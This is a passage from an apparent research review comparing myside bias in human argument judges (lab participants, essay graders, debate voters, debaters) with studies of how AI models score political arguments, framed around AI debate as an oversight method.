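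The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and used two kinds of bad argument. Half were appeals to authority, and half were inconsistent, meaning they included evidence against their own conclusion. For example, one argument for legal abortion said first that abortions are safe and protect lives, then that abortion promotes the idea that lives are disposable when inconvenient, and finally that women have a right to control their own bodies. Participants rated the inconsistent arguments higher than the appeals to authority, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that readers overlooked the contradictions because each piece of evidence was strong in itself.

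The inconsistent arguments also allowed a stricter test of bias. Because each one contained evidence for both sides, the researchers could write left-wing and right-wing versions with essentially the same sentences, changing the order and the conclusion. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. With ordinary matched arguments, a critic can say that one side's evidence was better, but that objection has little force here because both versions had the same evidence. The difference in ratings must come from differences between the readers, though that alone doesn't make it irrational.

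The finding that belief had three times the effect of quality needs careful interpretation, because the ratio depends on how bad the bad arguments are and compares the largest possible difference in belief with one particular difference in quality. In Deans-Browne and colleagues' experiment with 152 Americans, the own-side gap of 1.95 points applied only to people at either end of the belief scale. Someone one step from neutral would have a gap of about 0.65 points, which is less than the difference between good arguments and inconsistent ones. These figures imply that people with mild opinions would prefer a good argument for the other side to an inconsistent one for their own, but strongly committed people would not.

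The other concern is that the replication was not independent. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, the experiment with 152 Americans. Deans-Browne and Singmann worked on both that experiment and the original study. Many other teams have also found that people favour their own side, but the estimates of how large this effect is relative to the effect of argument quality come mostly from this team.

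### Fallacies in Finland

A much larger study looked only at bad arguments. Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, had 1,325 Finns rate 50 short fallacies on five topics: cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. They mixed in 20 strong arguments so that participants wouldn't see only bad ones. On each topic, half the fallacies supported a proposal and half opposed it. One was that the world shouldn't use more nuclear power because splitting atoms by force is unnatural. The researchers asked participants to be objective and to consider only how well each argument justified its claim.

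On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated fallacious arguments for their own side 2.63 on average and those for the other side 1.98, a gap of 0.65 points. The type of fallacy made a bigger difference, with personal attacks averaging 1.71 and slippery slopes, which predict disaster without evidence, averaging 2.67. A flaw that is easy to see lowers the score even when the reader likes the conclusion.

The experiments used different rating scales, so the table also gives each own-side gap as a share of its scale's range.

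| Experiment | Raters | Own-side gap in points | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord and colleagues | Students with firm views | 2.7 | 17% |
| Guess and Coppock | People online, for or against the death penalty | 3.2 | 20% |
| Marin and colleagues | Finns with an opinion on most of the topics | 0.65 | 16% |
| Deans-Browne and colleagues, 152 Americans | People at the ends of the belief scale | 1.95 | 39% |
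| *Differential Memory*, 112 Americans | People at the ends of the belief scale | 1.2 | 24% |

The last two figures are higher partly because they are estimates for people who completely accept one side and completely reject the other. They also differ considerably from each other, although the same laboratory produced both with similar arguments. Whether an AI judge seems less biased than people will probably depend on which of these figures it is compared with.

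### Arguments for and against a proposal

The own-side gap described so far combines ratings of arguments for and against a proposal, but Marin and colleagues found that the bias was stronger for arguments against. Participants' attitudes explained 29 percent of the variation in how they rated fallacies against the five proposals, and 13 percent for fallacies in favour. The researchers suggest that the negative wording made the flaws harder to spot, so participants' opinions had more influence on their ratings.

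Jirschitzka and colleagues found the opposite in four studies with 349 people. The studies used German arguments about two forms of online teaching (free university courses and learning on mobile devices). Experts had placed each argument on a scale from strongly against to strongly in favour. In all four studies, the reader's attitude affected the ratings of every argument in favour, and the effect was usually larger for the more extreme ones. For arguments against, attitude had a clear effect in only three of twelve cases.

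Other experiments show little difference. In Deans-Browne and colleagues' data, ratings differed by 0.30 points per step on the belief scale for arguments in favour of a claim and by 0.35 points for arguments against it. Edwards and Smith found correlations of similar size for both kinds. The evidence as a whole doesn't suggest a general rule, and the differences probably come from the topics and the wording. Testing a judge only on "abortion should be legal" may give a different result from testing it only on "abortion should be banned", so a fair comparison of people and AI models needs to use the same wording for both.

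### Who shows the bias

In their paper on human judges for debate, Irving and Askell considered selecting people with good judgement. Intelligence seems to do little to reduce myside bias, although it is an obvious criterion for choosing such people. Stanovich and West (2007) asked more than 1,400 university students to judge factual claims that bore on their own lives, and compared the answers of students in different situations, such as smokers and non-smokers judging a claim about smoking. The more intelligent students were about as biased as the others. Stanovich and West found much the same in 2008 for arguments about abortion and the drinking age.

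Open-mindedness seems a more promising criterion, but in most studies, people's scores on questionnaires that measure it don't predict their myside bias, which open-minded thinking is supposed to prevent. The questionnaires ask, for instance, whether people should take into account evidence against their opinions. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, call these findings disconcerting. They report that scores on their own questionnaire correlate with all 20 parts of a broad test of rational thinking that their group developed. Kahan and Corbin even found that open-minded liberals and conservatives disagreed more about climate change than less open-minded ones did, though later work by another group didn't find this.

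The Finnish study is more encouraging. Marin and colleagues combined measures of open-mindedness, scientific reasoning, resistance to tempting wrong answers, and low reliance on intuition into one score. People with higher scores gave lower ratings to fallacies, especially those on their own side, so the gap between their ratings of the two sides was smaller. The rating scale may partly explain this, because most people already gave low ratings to fallacies they disagreed with, which left careful thinkers little room to go lower. Since all the arguments analysed were bad, a person who rated everything harshly would also appear less biased. Attitudes still explained more of the variation in ratings than thinking skills did, at 21 percent compared with 7 percent.

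*Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* (2026) also found less bias among students with more prior knowledge and more developed beliefs about science. It measured how students divided their attention while reading and how many arguments they produced for each side afterwards. Neither measure is a rating of someone else's argument, so the result may not apply to judges.

The bias seems to depend more on the belief than on the person who holds it. Stanovich and Toplak report that people who are very biased on one subject are not usually very biased on another, whereas some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. They distinguish ordinary beliefs from convictions, which people hold with emotional commitment. If you learned that all roses on some distant planet are brown, you would probably accept it, because observation can settle what color roses are. But you would want to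 argue if you learned that the planet's inhabitants think left-handed people are morally inferior, because your own belief about left-handed people expresses a value.

Edwards and Smith's experiments are consistent with this. The two issues on which their students showed no clear bias were the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers. Students had said they knew less and felt less strongly about these issues than about most of the others. In a second experiment, 85 Brown University students, chosen to have similar knowledge of the death penalty, rated a single argument about it. Opponents and supporters disagreed about the argument, as expected, and those who found it unwelcome rated it especially low if they had strong feelings. The evidence for this is thin, because the test of whether feelings changed the size of the bias fell just short of the usual threshold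 for statistical significance. Strong feelings aren't necessary for the bias, however, since students with moderate views in the first experiment also tended to favour their own side.

This makes it hard to find unbiased judges through a general test of intelligence or open-mindedness. A school or AI developer might do better to ask candidates for their views on the question being judged and avoid those with strong convictions about it. On subjects such as abortion, that could exclude many of the people who know the most.

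### Left and right

Stanovich and Toplak report that conservatives score somewhat lower than liberals on questionnaires about open-minded thinking, but don't show a larger myside bias. These findings are compatible because the questionnaires predict the bias poorly. A 2019 meta-analysis of 51 experiments by Ditto and colleagues also found about the same amount of partisan bias among American liberals and conservatives.

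Baron and Jost disputed this in a reply the same year, arguing that the original experiments used topics and materials chosen for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between the two sides. They also objected to calling the effect a bias without a standard of accuracy to compare it with.

The first objection is serious because the bias varies so much between topics. If experimenters choose issues on which both sides have strong convictions, they will probably find bias on both sides. An average over such issues is weak evidence of how biased liberals and conservatives are on issues that matter mainly to one of them. But for judges of heated political questions, the issues on which both sides have strong convictions are the relevant ones, and the evidence for rough symmetry on those is fairly good. The test with reordered sentences also showed the bias on both sides. If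 the symmetry holds, the direction in which a group of graders leans depends only on how many graders come from each side.

### How far the results apply to real judges

The people in these experiments were mostly students or online volunteers, and nobody had trained them to judge arguments. They also had little reason to try hard, because their rewards didn't depend on how accurate their ratings were. Edwards and Smith paid participants in their first experiment a flat five dollars. Jirschitzka and colleagues offered students a chance to win 20 euros, and most of the Finnish participants received only a description of their own thinking style. Real graders may have to justify a mark to a colleague or a parent, which could make them more careful.

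The task also differed, because participants scored single arguments of one sentence to one short paragraph and never had to decide which side had won. In Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiments, they saw only one argument on each topic. A judge who hears both sides together may notice that she is holding them to different standards, but she may also have more material to build a case for the side she prefers. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger.

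Two of the four studies by Jirschitzka and colleagues offer some evidence on whether expertise would help. The participants were visitors to a website about digital teaching, and most worked in education. They rated their own knowledge of the subject much higher than the students rated theirs, but their attitudes still affected how they rated arguments in favour.

Knowing about argumentation doesn't seem to reduce the bias either. About a third of the Finnish participants reported knowing at least as much about it as a university course would teach. Participants who were more familiar with argumentation rated fallacies slightly lower, but they marked down fallacies on their own side about as much as those on the other side, so the gap narrowed little. Training to mark essays to a common standard differs from such courses in that it usually includes practice on sample essays and feedback on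 the marks.

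## Political bias among essay graders and debate judges

Instructors who mark political essays usually know the subject better than the volunteers in the laboratory experiments did, and they have more practice. In the United States, they also lean Democratic as a group. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, matched staff lists from 33 state flagship universities with voter records. At the average university, 41 percent of the faculty were Democrats and 12 percent were Republicans, and most of the others belonged to no party or weren't registered to vote. Democrats were more common in the humanities and social sciences, where students are most likely to write about politics.

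If these instructors were as biased as the volunteers, conservative students would tend to get lower marks for political essays. Many American conservatives suspect something like this happens. Most studies of grading have not found such bias, but some were unlikely to detect it even if it existed.

### Experiments with instructors

The experiment closest to the laboratory studies is by Musgrave and Rom (2015), who asked instructors to grade answers to political essay questions. The answers strongly supported either the Democratic or the Republican Party, and the instructors also learned whether the student was a Democrat or a Republican. Woodzicka, Boudreau and Hayne (2024) write in *Do professors favor liberal students?* that this study and others like it have generally found that liberal instructors don't give lower grades to conservative students or higher grades to liberal ones.

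Musgrave and Rom's graders had an opportunity to show myside bias because the essays took sides. But the study's purpose was easy to guess. An instructor who receives a strongly partisan essay and is told the student's party may well suspect a study of political bias and take care to look fair. Woodzicka and colleagues worried about this, so they tried a subtler cue.

Researchers showed 98 American professors a short profile of a student called Olivia O'Connor. In one version, her photograph showed pink streaks in her hair, a nose ring and a colourful crocheted top. In the other, she wore pearls and business clothes, with her brown hair in a bun. The professors then read her argument that university dining halls should stay open 24 hours a day and rated its logic from 1 to 6. The researchers had written the argument to be somewhat logical but easy to criticise.

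The professors thought the pink-haired student was more liberal, but the photograph had no significant effect on how logical they found her argument. The 73 liberals showed no clear preference. The 25 conservatives gave the student with the bun 4.17 on average and the one with pink hair 3.56, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. Assuming the liberals had no preference at all, the average of the two groups' own-side gaps is about 0.3 points, or 6 percent of the scale, compared with 16 percent or more in the laboratory experiments.

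The study was too small to measure this gap precisely. *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Partisan Bias in Liberals and Conservatives* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues) found an average bias of about half a standard deviation across 51 experiments, which would be about 0.4 points on the professors' scale. With 98 professors, only a quarter of them conservative, the study had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

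The bigger problem is that the essay was about opening hours for dining halls, which are not a partisan issue, so the professors' politics gave them little reason to agree or disagree with the argument. The experiment tested whether professors favour students who look like political allies. A professor who doesn't do this might still mark down an essay against abortion rights because she disagrees with it. The experiment was also a weak test of favouritism, since the professors took the student with the bun for a moderate rather than a conservative.

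This makes the study less useful for a comparison with AI judges. A school can remove names and photographs from essays before a human or an AI grades them, but it can't remove the position an essay argues for. Musgrave and Rom's result is therefore more relevant, even though their graders may have guessed what the study was about.

### Grading records

Records of real grades avoid the problem of suspicious participants, because the instructors who gave the grades were not taking part in an experiment. But the records seldom include the essays, so researchers can't check whether two students did equally good work.

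Bar and Zussman (2012), in *Partisan Grading*, studied 59,874 grades given at an elite American university between 2000 and 2004. They used voter registration to identify the professors' parties. Of the 417 professors in the final data, 27 were Republicans and the rest were Democrats.

The Republicans spread their grades more widely. They gave the top grade, A+, 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for the Democrats, and gave C− or lower 6.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent. The difference between Republicans' and Democrats' grades depended on students' scores on the SAT, a university admissions test. A student with a perfect score could expect a grade 0.30 points higher from a Republican than from a Democrat, which is the difference between an A and an A+. A student with the lowest score in the data could expect a grade 0.54 points lower from a Republican.

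Bar and Zussman also found that the grade gap between Black and White students was wider in courses taught by Republicans. It was 0.22 points wider when they compared the same students' grades from professors of both parties. A second analysis, which controlled for SAT scores but did not track individual students, put the gap at 0.27 points with Democrats and 0.42 with Republicans. The data can't show whether Republicans marked Black students too harshly, Democrats marked them too generously, or both, because nobody knows what the gap would have been under neutral marking. The professors may also have taught differently, which would affect how much students learned.

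Despite its title, the paper doesn't show that professors favour students who share their politics. The records don't include the students' politics, and some of the courses were in the natural sciences, where students rarely argue for a political position. In the rating equation, the wider spread of grades suggests that Republicans gave more weight to quality (a larger q), if SAT scores are a reasonable stand-in for the quality of students' work. It doesn't show how much weight either party's professors gave to agreement. With only 27 Republicans, a few unusually strict graders could also have affected the results.

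In *What's in a grade?*, Kemmelmeier, Danielson and Basten (2005) followed 3,890 students who entered a large public university in the late 1990s. Before starting their courses, the students had placed themselves on a five-point political scale from far left to far right. The researchers compared grades in two groups of subjects, controlling for test scores, sex, ethnicity and family background. One group included sociology, cultural anthropology, women's studies and African American studies, and the other consisted of business and economics.

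In sociology and similar subjects, conservative and liberal students got about the same grades throughout their four years. In business and economics, conservatives did slightly better. The paper's estimates imply that by the end of the fourth year, the difference there was about 0.18 grade points between a student who identified as conservative and one who identified as liberal. The analysis of students who kept taking both kinds of course found a much larger difference, about 1.5 points, but this figure deserves little weight because only nine of the original 104 students were still taking both kinds in their fourth year.

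Kemmelmeier and colleagues doubt that biased grading explains conservative students' advantage in business and economics. Instructors of large classes rarely know their students' politics, and many use multiple-choice tests, which leave no room for judgement. If instructors favoured conservatives, the advantage should have been larger in small classes, where they know their students better and probably set more written work. It was about the same in classes with fewer than 50 students as in larger ones. The researchers suggest that conservative students may have found the material more interesting or more useful for their careers, and worked harder.

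Two earlier studies seem to conflict with the finding for sociology and similar subjects. Van Laar and colleagues (1999) and Sidanius and colleagues (2003) found that students in these subjects who held more racist attitudes had lower grades. Kemmelmeier and colleagues object that both studies used each student's average across all courses, including those outside the main subject, and did not control for test scores. The low grades may therefore have come from other departments, or from weaker preparation before university. Racism also differs from conservatism, though the researchers expected the two to have similar effects.

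A larger study found a small advantage for liberals. *Study Snapshot*, a summary from the American Educational Research Association (AERA), reports that the most liberal student would have a grade average 0.16 points above that of the most conservative student, all else being equal. Test scores and demographic differences mattered far more. Al-Gharbi's *(Why) Liberal Faculty Don’t Discriminate Against Conservative Students in Grading* describes what appears to be the same study, which covered more than 7,200 undergraduates across the country. The gap between liberals and conservatives in general was less than a tenth of a point.

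A grade average is a poor measure of myside bias, so these small differences are less reassuring than they look. Suppose instructors had an own-side gap of 0.65 points on a four-point grade scale, the same share of the scale as the gap among the Finns who rated fallacies. In a faculty with 29 percentage points more Democrats than Republicans, a conservative would lose an average of about 0.19 points on each political essay. If political essays made up a tenth of her marks, her grade average would fall by only 0.02 points. No study of this kind could reliably detect such a small effect, even though she would lose 0.65 points whenever an instructor from the other side, rather than her own, marked her essay.

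The same calculation suggests that myside bias explains little of the 0.16-point advantage for the most liberal students. Differences in interests, study habits or choice of courses could easily matter more. Baum and colleagues found that liberal students take more courses with Democratic instructors, and conservative students take more with Republicans, especially once they can choose electives. If conservatives avoid the instructors who would mark them down, grading records will understate how biased those instructors are.

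Kemmelmeier and colleagues' finding of no noticeable penalty in sociology and similar subjects is harder to dismiss. Students in these courses probably write about politics more often, and the instructors probably lean further to the left, so a bias as large as the volunteers' should be easier to see. The finding is therefore some evidence that instructors are less biased than volunteers. It would be stronger if the group of subjects hadn't also included nursing and education, where much of the work is not political, or if the researchers had been able to compare essays with their marks.

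### Why graders may be fairer than volunteers

One possible reason is that instructors have more to lose. Al-Gharbi, a sociologist, argues that they tend to mark too generously because they dislike arguing about grades with students and don't want bad teaching evaluations. They also have little reason to punish an undergraduate for her opinions, since she will soon leave the university and they can put her views down to youth and inexperience. He thinks political discrimination is a more serious problem in doctoral admissions, hiring and peer review, where a disagreement can affect a professor's own career and research.

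Al-Gharbi offers this explanation without testing it. If instructors are fair to undergraduates partly because they don't take students' arguments very seriously, they may be less fair to an able opponent. That would be a problem for the AI debate proposals, in which the debaters are supposed to be at least as capable as the judge. Judging them may be more like peer review than like grading undergraduate essays.

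Generous marking can also hide a bias. An instructor who gives nearly everyone an A or a B will show only a small gap in grade points between essays she agrees with and essays she disagrees with, even if agreement matters as much to her as quality does. None of the grading studies reports the ratio of the effect of agreement to the effect of quality, because none also varied the quality of political essays in a controlled way.

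Marking criteria might reduce the bias itself. Experiment volunteers are usually just told to judge the strength of an argument and have to decide what that means. A grader may have a list of things to look for, such as relevant evidence and a reply to the main objection, and colleagues who would notice an odd mark. Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* recommends standard criteria for a similar reason, based on an experiment about race. Practice could also help, because an instructor who has marked a hundred essays on gun control has seen good and bad versions of both sides, whereas a volunteer may be reading the opposing argument carefully for the first time.

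If experience, criteria and accountability make graders fairer, a school that wants to replace them with an AI judge should compare the AI with a human baseline below the laboratory figures. If the studies were just too weak to detect the bias, those figures are the better guide. Suspicion might explain Musgrave and Rom's result, but not the result for sociology courses, where nobody was taking part in an experiment. The two studies reached similar results despite having different weaknesses, so instructors seem likely to have a smaller own-side gap on undergraduate essays than volunteers do, though the evidence is too thin to say how much smaller.

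### Votes in online debates

On the website debate.org, members debated claims such as "preschool is a waste of time" in up to five written rounds, and other members voted. Voters recorded which side they agreed with before and after the debate. They also said which debater had behaved better, written more correctly, used more reliable sources and made more convincing arguments. The vote for more convincing arguments was worth the most points.

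Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, used these votes to compare the influence of voters' beliefs with that of the debaters' language, and concluded that the beliefs mattered more. Their collection contains 67,315 debates and nearly 200,000 votes. Many members had also listed their politics, religion and opinions on controversial issues.

The researchers built statistical models to predict each voter's choice. Some models used only how the voter's politics, religion and opinions compared with those of the two debaters. Others used only features of the text, such as its length, tone, and how often it cited sources or contained swear words. If the first kind of model predicts better, the voter's identity is more informative than the measured features of the text.

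Durmus and Cardie took political debates between a liberal and a conservative and predicted which debater a liberal or conservative voter would give more points. The voters' task is fairly close to a debate judge's. A political label was also a good guide to what someone believed. A model could tell liberals from conservatives 92 percent of the time using only members' opinions on controversial issues, compared with 58 percent for always guessing "conservative".

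Among the religious debates, they chose those between an atheist and a Christian, and looked only at atheist and Christian voters who had changed their minds. They tried to predict which debater had won each voter over. Always guessing the side that won more often was right 56 percent of the time. A model that used only whether the voter shared a debater's religion was right 65 percent of the time, so voters tended to move towards the debater who shared their beliefs.

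However, a model that used only the debaters' personal pronouns and the positive or negative associations of their words was also right 65 percent of the time. The best model combining religion and language was right 66 percent of the time. These figures don't show that beliefs matter more than language in debates on religious topics. They suggest the two kinds of information overlap, perhaps because atheists and Christians write differently and the winning side was often the one with more sympathetic voters.

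Counting pronouns and swear words is a crude way to measure the quality of an argument. A better measure would probably predict votes more accurately from the text, which would make the voters' beliefs seem less important by comparison, even though the voters had not changed. The laboratory comparisons of belief with quality had a similar weakness.

Nobody matched the arguments or assigned voters to debates at random. A Christian who changes her mind after reading a Christian debater may be responding to arguments from premises that she accepts and an atheist does not. Given her beliefs, those arguments are stronger. Members also chose which debates to read, and could vote for a friend or against a rival. The votes are good evidence that people's verdicts follow their beliefs, but they don't give a clean estimate of the own-side gap.

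Still, they help show whether hearing an opponent's objections corrects the bias, which the laboratory experiments left open. Voters on debate.org could read both sides, usually over at least three rounds of argument, and their beliefs still predicted their verdicts. Having an opponent in the debate may reduce the bias among untrained judges, but it evidently does not remove it.

### Supporters watching a presidential debate

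Munro and colleagues (2002) studied people who watched a 1996 presidential debate between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole. Viewers rated the arguments of the candidate they already preferred as stronger. Both candidates had supporters in the study, so a better performance by one of them can't explain the difference in ratings.

A presidential debate is an extreme case, because the viewers know the speakers and many have already decided how to vote. A Dole supporter may like his argument about taxes because she wants lower taxes, trusts Dole, or wants him to win. Only the first reason is myside bias about the question under debate. An AI debate can remove the other two by using two copies of the same system, so the judge has no reason to prefer either speaker. Partisan viewers would therefore probably show less bias if they judged an anonymous debate.

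### Debaters who come to believe their own side

In all of these studies, people had formed their beliefs beforehand, perhaps for good reasons. Debating competitions show the effect of taking a side more clearly, because the organisers randomly assign students to argue for or against a policy.

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) ran experiments at international debating competitions. They asked debaters about facts relevant to the motion and paid them for accurate answers. Debaters' factual beliefs moved towards whatever helped their assigned side, and the debaters became more confident in that side's position. An earlier version of the paper, based on two competitions, also reports a shift in attitudes.

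The change happened before the debate started, so preparing to argue for a position was enough to produce it. Neither an hour of argument with the other side nor a tenfold increase in the payment for accuracy removed it. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies of self-persuasion, perhaps because experienced debaters know that their side is arbitrary. But the debaters still did not fully correct for the effect of their side.

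The debaters' beliefs differed only because they were randomly assigned to different sides, which rules out the defence that people doubt unwelcome arguments because of what they already know. Each group had probably thought of more reasons for its own side, but the debaters knew why their reasons were one-sided and should have allowed for that. It is hard to see how both groups could have been right to move in opposite directions.

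The debate did not undo the effect, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that argument will correct a biased judge. This evidence is not decisive, because debaters want to win and spend the hour looking for weaknesses in their opponents' arguments, which is not a judge's task. The finding applies more directly to people who have recently argued for one side and are then asked to judge, such as an activist who volunteers to evaluate AI debates about her own cause. Paying her for accurate verdicts may not be enough to make her impartial.

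### Tournament judges

Judges at debating tournaments would be a much better comparison for AI judges than debaters or website voters. They are experienced at weighing both sides, and their task is to decide who argued better, even when they disagree with the winner. But Schwardmann and colleagues measured debaters' beliefs, and the online votes came from ordinary members of the site, so neither study compares experienced judges' decisions with their politics.

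A sound test would be to ask the judges for their opinions well before they learn the motions, and then compare their ballots. The best cases would be debates with several judges who disagree about the motion, because they all hear the same speeches. The judges would have to vote before discussing the debate, since discussion could hide their disagreement.

If judges who support a motion vote for the proposing side 55 percent of the time and judges who oppose it do so 45 percent of the time, the test would need nearly 800 ballots, split evenly between the two groups, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This assumes the ballots are independent. A single tournament might not provide that many ballots on motions that divide its judges. If nearly all the judges were on the left, there would also be too few opponents of left-wing motions for a comparison.

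Filling this gap with a figure from another group would be a mistake. The results for instructors suggest that experience and accountability may reduce the bias, which would make tournament judges fairer than the voters on debate.org. But the results for debaters suggest that experience with both sides of an argument doesn't eliminate it. An AI judge that is less biased than untrained online voters could therefore still be more biased than a good tournament judge.

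## Experiments on how AI judges score political arguments

AI judges are much easier to test than tournament judges. A researcher can give a model the same essay a hundred times, change one sentence, or ask for its opinion in a separate conversation. But most research on political bias in language models has examined the opinions they express, and much less has examined how they score other people's arguments.

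### A model's opinions and its scores

A model that usually answers that the state should abolish the death penalty may still give a high score to a good argument for keeping it, while one that refuses to give an opinion may score one side's arguments higher. A lean in a model's own answers is therefore a good reason to test its scoring, but how it scores arguments can't be inferred from its answers alone.

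Most models lean left in their answers, at least by American standards. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to respond to politicians' social media posts. Most of the models favoured posts by Democrats over posts by Republicans. One of the newest, GPT-5.6 Luna, supported 42 percent of posts by Russia's opposition and 4 percent of those by its ruling bloc. The posts were not matched, so a model may have opposed some of them for containing a personal attack or an unsupported claim. The opinions were also unstable. In a test of one model, Gemma 3 12B, using multiple-choice questions, a reply to the politician and a comment on the post, the model took a clear and matching position across all three for only 714 of 2,000 posts.

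*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of answers from 24 models. Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant on 18 of the 30 questions. Participants rated xAI, the maker of Grok, second among eight companies for left-leaning slant. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) reports a different result for Grok. Three AI judges scored eight models' responses in 20 role-plays about political conflicts, on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, while Grok averaged −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The results may differ because Grok changed between versions or because the studies measured different things.

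Khetan and Khetan also checked their judges with three control texts. On average, the judges gave +50.1 to a left-leaning text, −62.3 to a right-leaning text and +15.5 to a balanced one. If the judges place everything about 15 points too far left, the seven left-leaning models should be at about 9 to 23, and Grok at about −23. But this correction rests on a single text of each kind. The balanced text may have leaned slightly left, and the right-leaning text may have been more extreme than the left-leaning one. The scores also measure a text's political position, not the quality of its argument, so a judge could place every text correctly and still give right-wing texts lower marks for quality.

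Khetan and Khetan chose Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because the models' own answers in early tests had ranged from the furthest right to the furthest left. Yet the three gave the balanced text similar scores, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. This is some evidence that a model's opinions don't carry over directly into its judgements. However, if the scores for that text were wrong, averaging them wouldn't correct the error, because all three judges would have made it.

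In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 27,828 answers from six AI systems, including themselves. The two judges' agreement varied by topic. One of Grok's results on Nazism changed sign depending on the judge, because the answers were single words that the judges interpreted differently. Measurements of political lean often depend on AI judges, so a bias in the judges can distort them.

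Some researchers have directly measured the scores given by reward models, which rate another model's answers during its training. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) describes earlier research in which some reward models scored left-leaning statements higher, even when the models had been trained on objectively true statements instead of people's preferences. A bare statement contains no reasoning to assess, so these scores don't show how the same models would treat a well-argued essay.

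### Human experiments repeated with models

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four studies of political motivated reasoning. The studies were published between 2013 and 2016 and had 8,558 human participants in total. Two of them asked participants to rate arguments as well as give their opinions.

In an experiment by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), Americans read arguments for and against oil drilling or the DREAM Act, a bill to let some undocumented immigrants who arrived as children stay legally. Each side's argument was either strong or weak. Some people read nothing about the parties, some read where the parties stood, and some also read that they were polarised. Everyone rated the arguments and their own support for the policy from 1 to 7. People favoured their party's side, both in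 their opinions and in their ratings of the arguments, only when they had read that the parties were polarised. The experiment is a useful comparison for AI judges because it varied the strength of the arguments separately from the pressure to side with a party.

The other study, by Mullinix (2016), was about tax cuts and an education bill. Mullinix kept the arguments on each topic the same and varied the parties' endorsements, how polarised the parties seemed, and how much the issue affected the reader personally.

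Pate and colleagues collected at least 44 answers from each model in each condition, or as many as the model would give. They subtracted the average rating of the arguments against a policy from the average rating of those for it. They then compared the models' results with people's using Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of conditions the model and the people rank in the same order. Tau runs from −1 to 1, and if there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that they agree on 70 percent of the pairs. Where the original results were split by party, they compared the models with Democrats.

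For the materials from Druckman and colleagues, seven models gave enough ratings to analyse. Six models' ratings correlated moderately with people's ratings, between 0.38 and 0.52. The seventh model's correlation was weak and could be due to chance. For Mullinix's materials, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.18, and none was statistically significant.

The difference makes sense because Druckman and colleagues varied the strength of the arguments, which gave people and models real differences to agree on. Mullinix didn't, so on each topic people's ratings could differ between conditions only because of the circumstances or chance. A perfectly fair judge would have ignored the circumstances, so its ratings would have correlated little with people's.

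Only three of the models gave steady ratings across Mullinix's conditions, and most had trouble telling strong arguments from weak ones. A judge should clearly prefer a strong argument for a policy to a weak argument against it. On oil drilling, o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 showed some of this expected pattern, and on the DREAM Act only Gemini 2.0 Flash did. In the rating equation, the models that had this trouble gave little weight to quality, so even a small own-side gap could determine their verdicts.

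The models' ratings of the arguments were also more weakly linked to their opinions on the policies than people's were. Among people, the correlation (tau) was 0.79 in the study by Druckman and colleagues and 0.90 in Mullinix's. Among the models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first study and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second. Pate and colleagues see the weaker link as inconsistency, since a model that finds the arguments for a policy stronger should support it more.

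That is a reasonable criticism of a model that has to decide which side is right, but a close link between opinions and ratings isn't always good in a judge of argument quality. In Mullinix's study, people's ratings rose and fell with their opinions although the arguments on each topic stayed the same, as we would expect from myside bias. Differences between the two topics may explain part of the link. A fair judge can oppose a policy and still give a high score to a good argument for it, which would weaken the link. Careless scoring would also weaken it, and we can't tell from these figures which is the cause.

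Many of the models often refused to answer. The researchers dropped a model from an analysis if more than 10 percent of its answers were missing in any condition. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B gave enough answers in all four studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't give enough in any of them. With the materials from Druckman and colleagues, six models refused mainly in the control conditions, where they had no arguments to read. In a study about an energy law, Claude 3 Haiku refused only when the prompt said that participants would have to justify their party affiliation.

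If a model refuses to mark some essays, a grading system could be unfair even if every score the model gives is fair. For example, a model might refuse to mark essays that mention a political party, and those essays would then go to a human marker with a different standard. If one side's essays mentioned parties more often, more of that side's essays would be marked to the human's standard.

Pate and colleagues conclude that models don't reproduce human motivated reasoning, even when asked to explain their answers. The models could still be biased. The human studies bring out a bias by drawing attention to parties, and a model with no party might not react to that but still favour one side in every condition. If a model added a point to every argument for the DREAM Act, the order of the DREAM Act conditions would stay the same, and a measure based on order could miss the bias completely.

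The models were also mostly small, and some date from 2024. Their trouble with strong and weak arguments may be weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Results from a better model would still be hard to interpret, because a judge can differ from people by being fairer, being biased in another way, or scoring at random.

### Debaters arguing against their own beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested an AI judge on full debates. They first asked four models for their opinions on 300 questions with no agreed answer, many of them moral dilemmas. Each model answered every question five times and then answered reworded versions. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent. The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

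In one format, both debaters wrote at the same time. Each debater argued both sides of every question, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers interpret this as support for the premise of AI safety via debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

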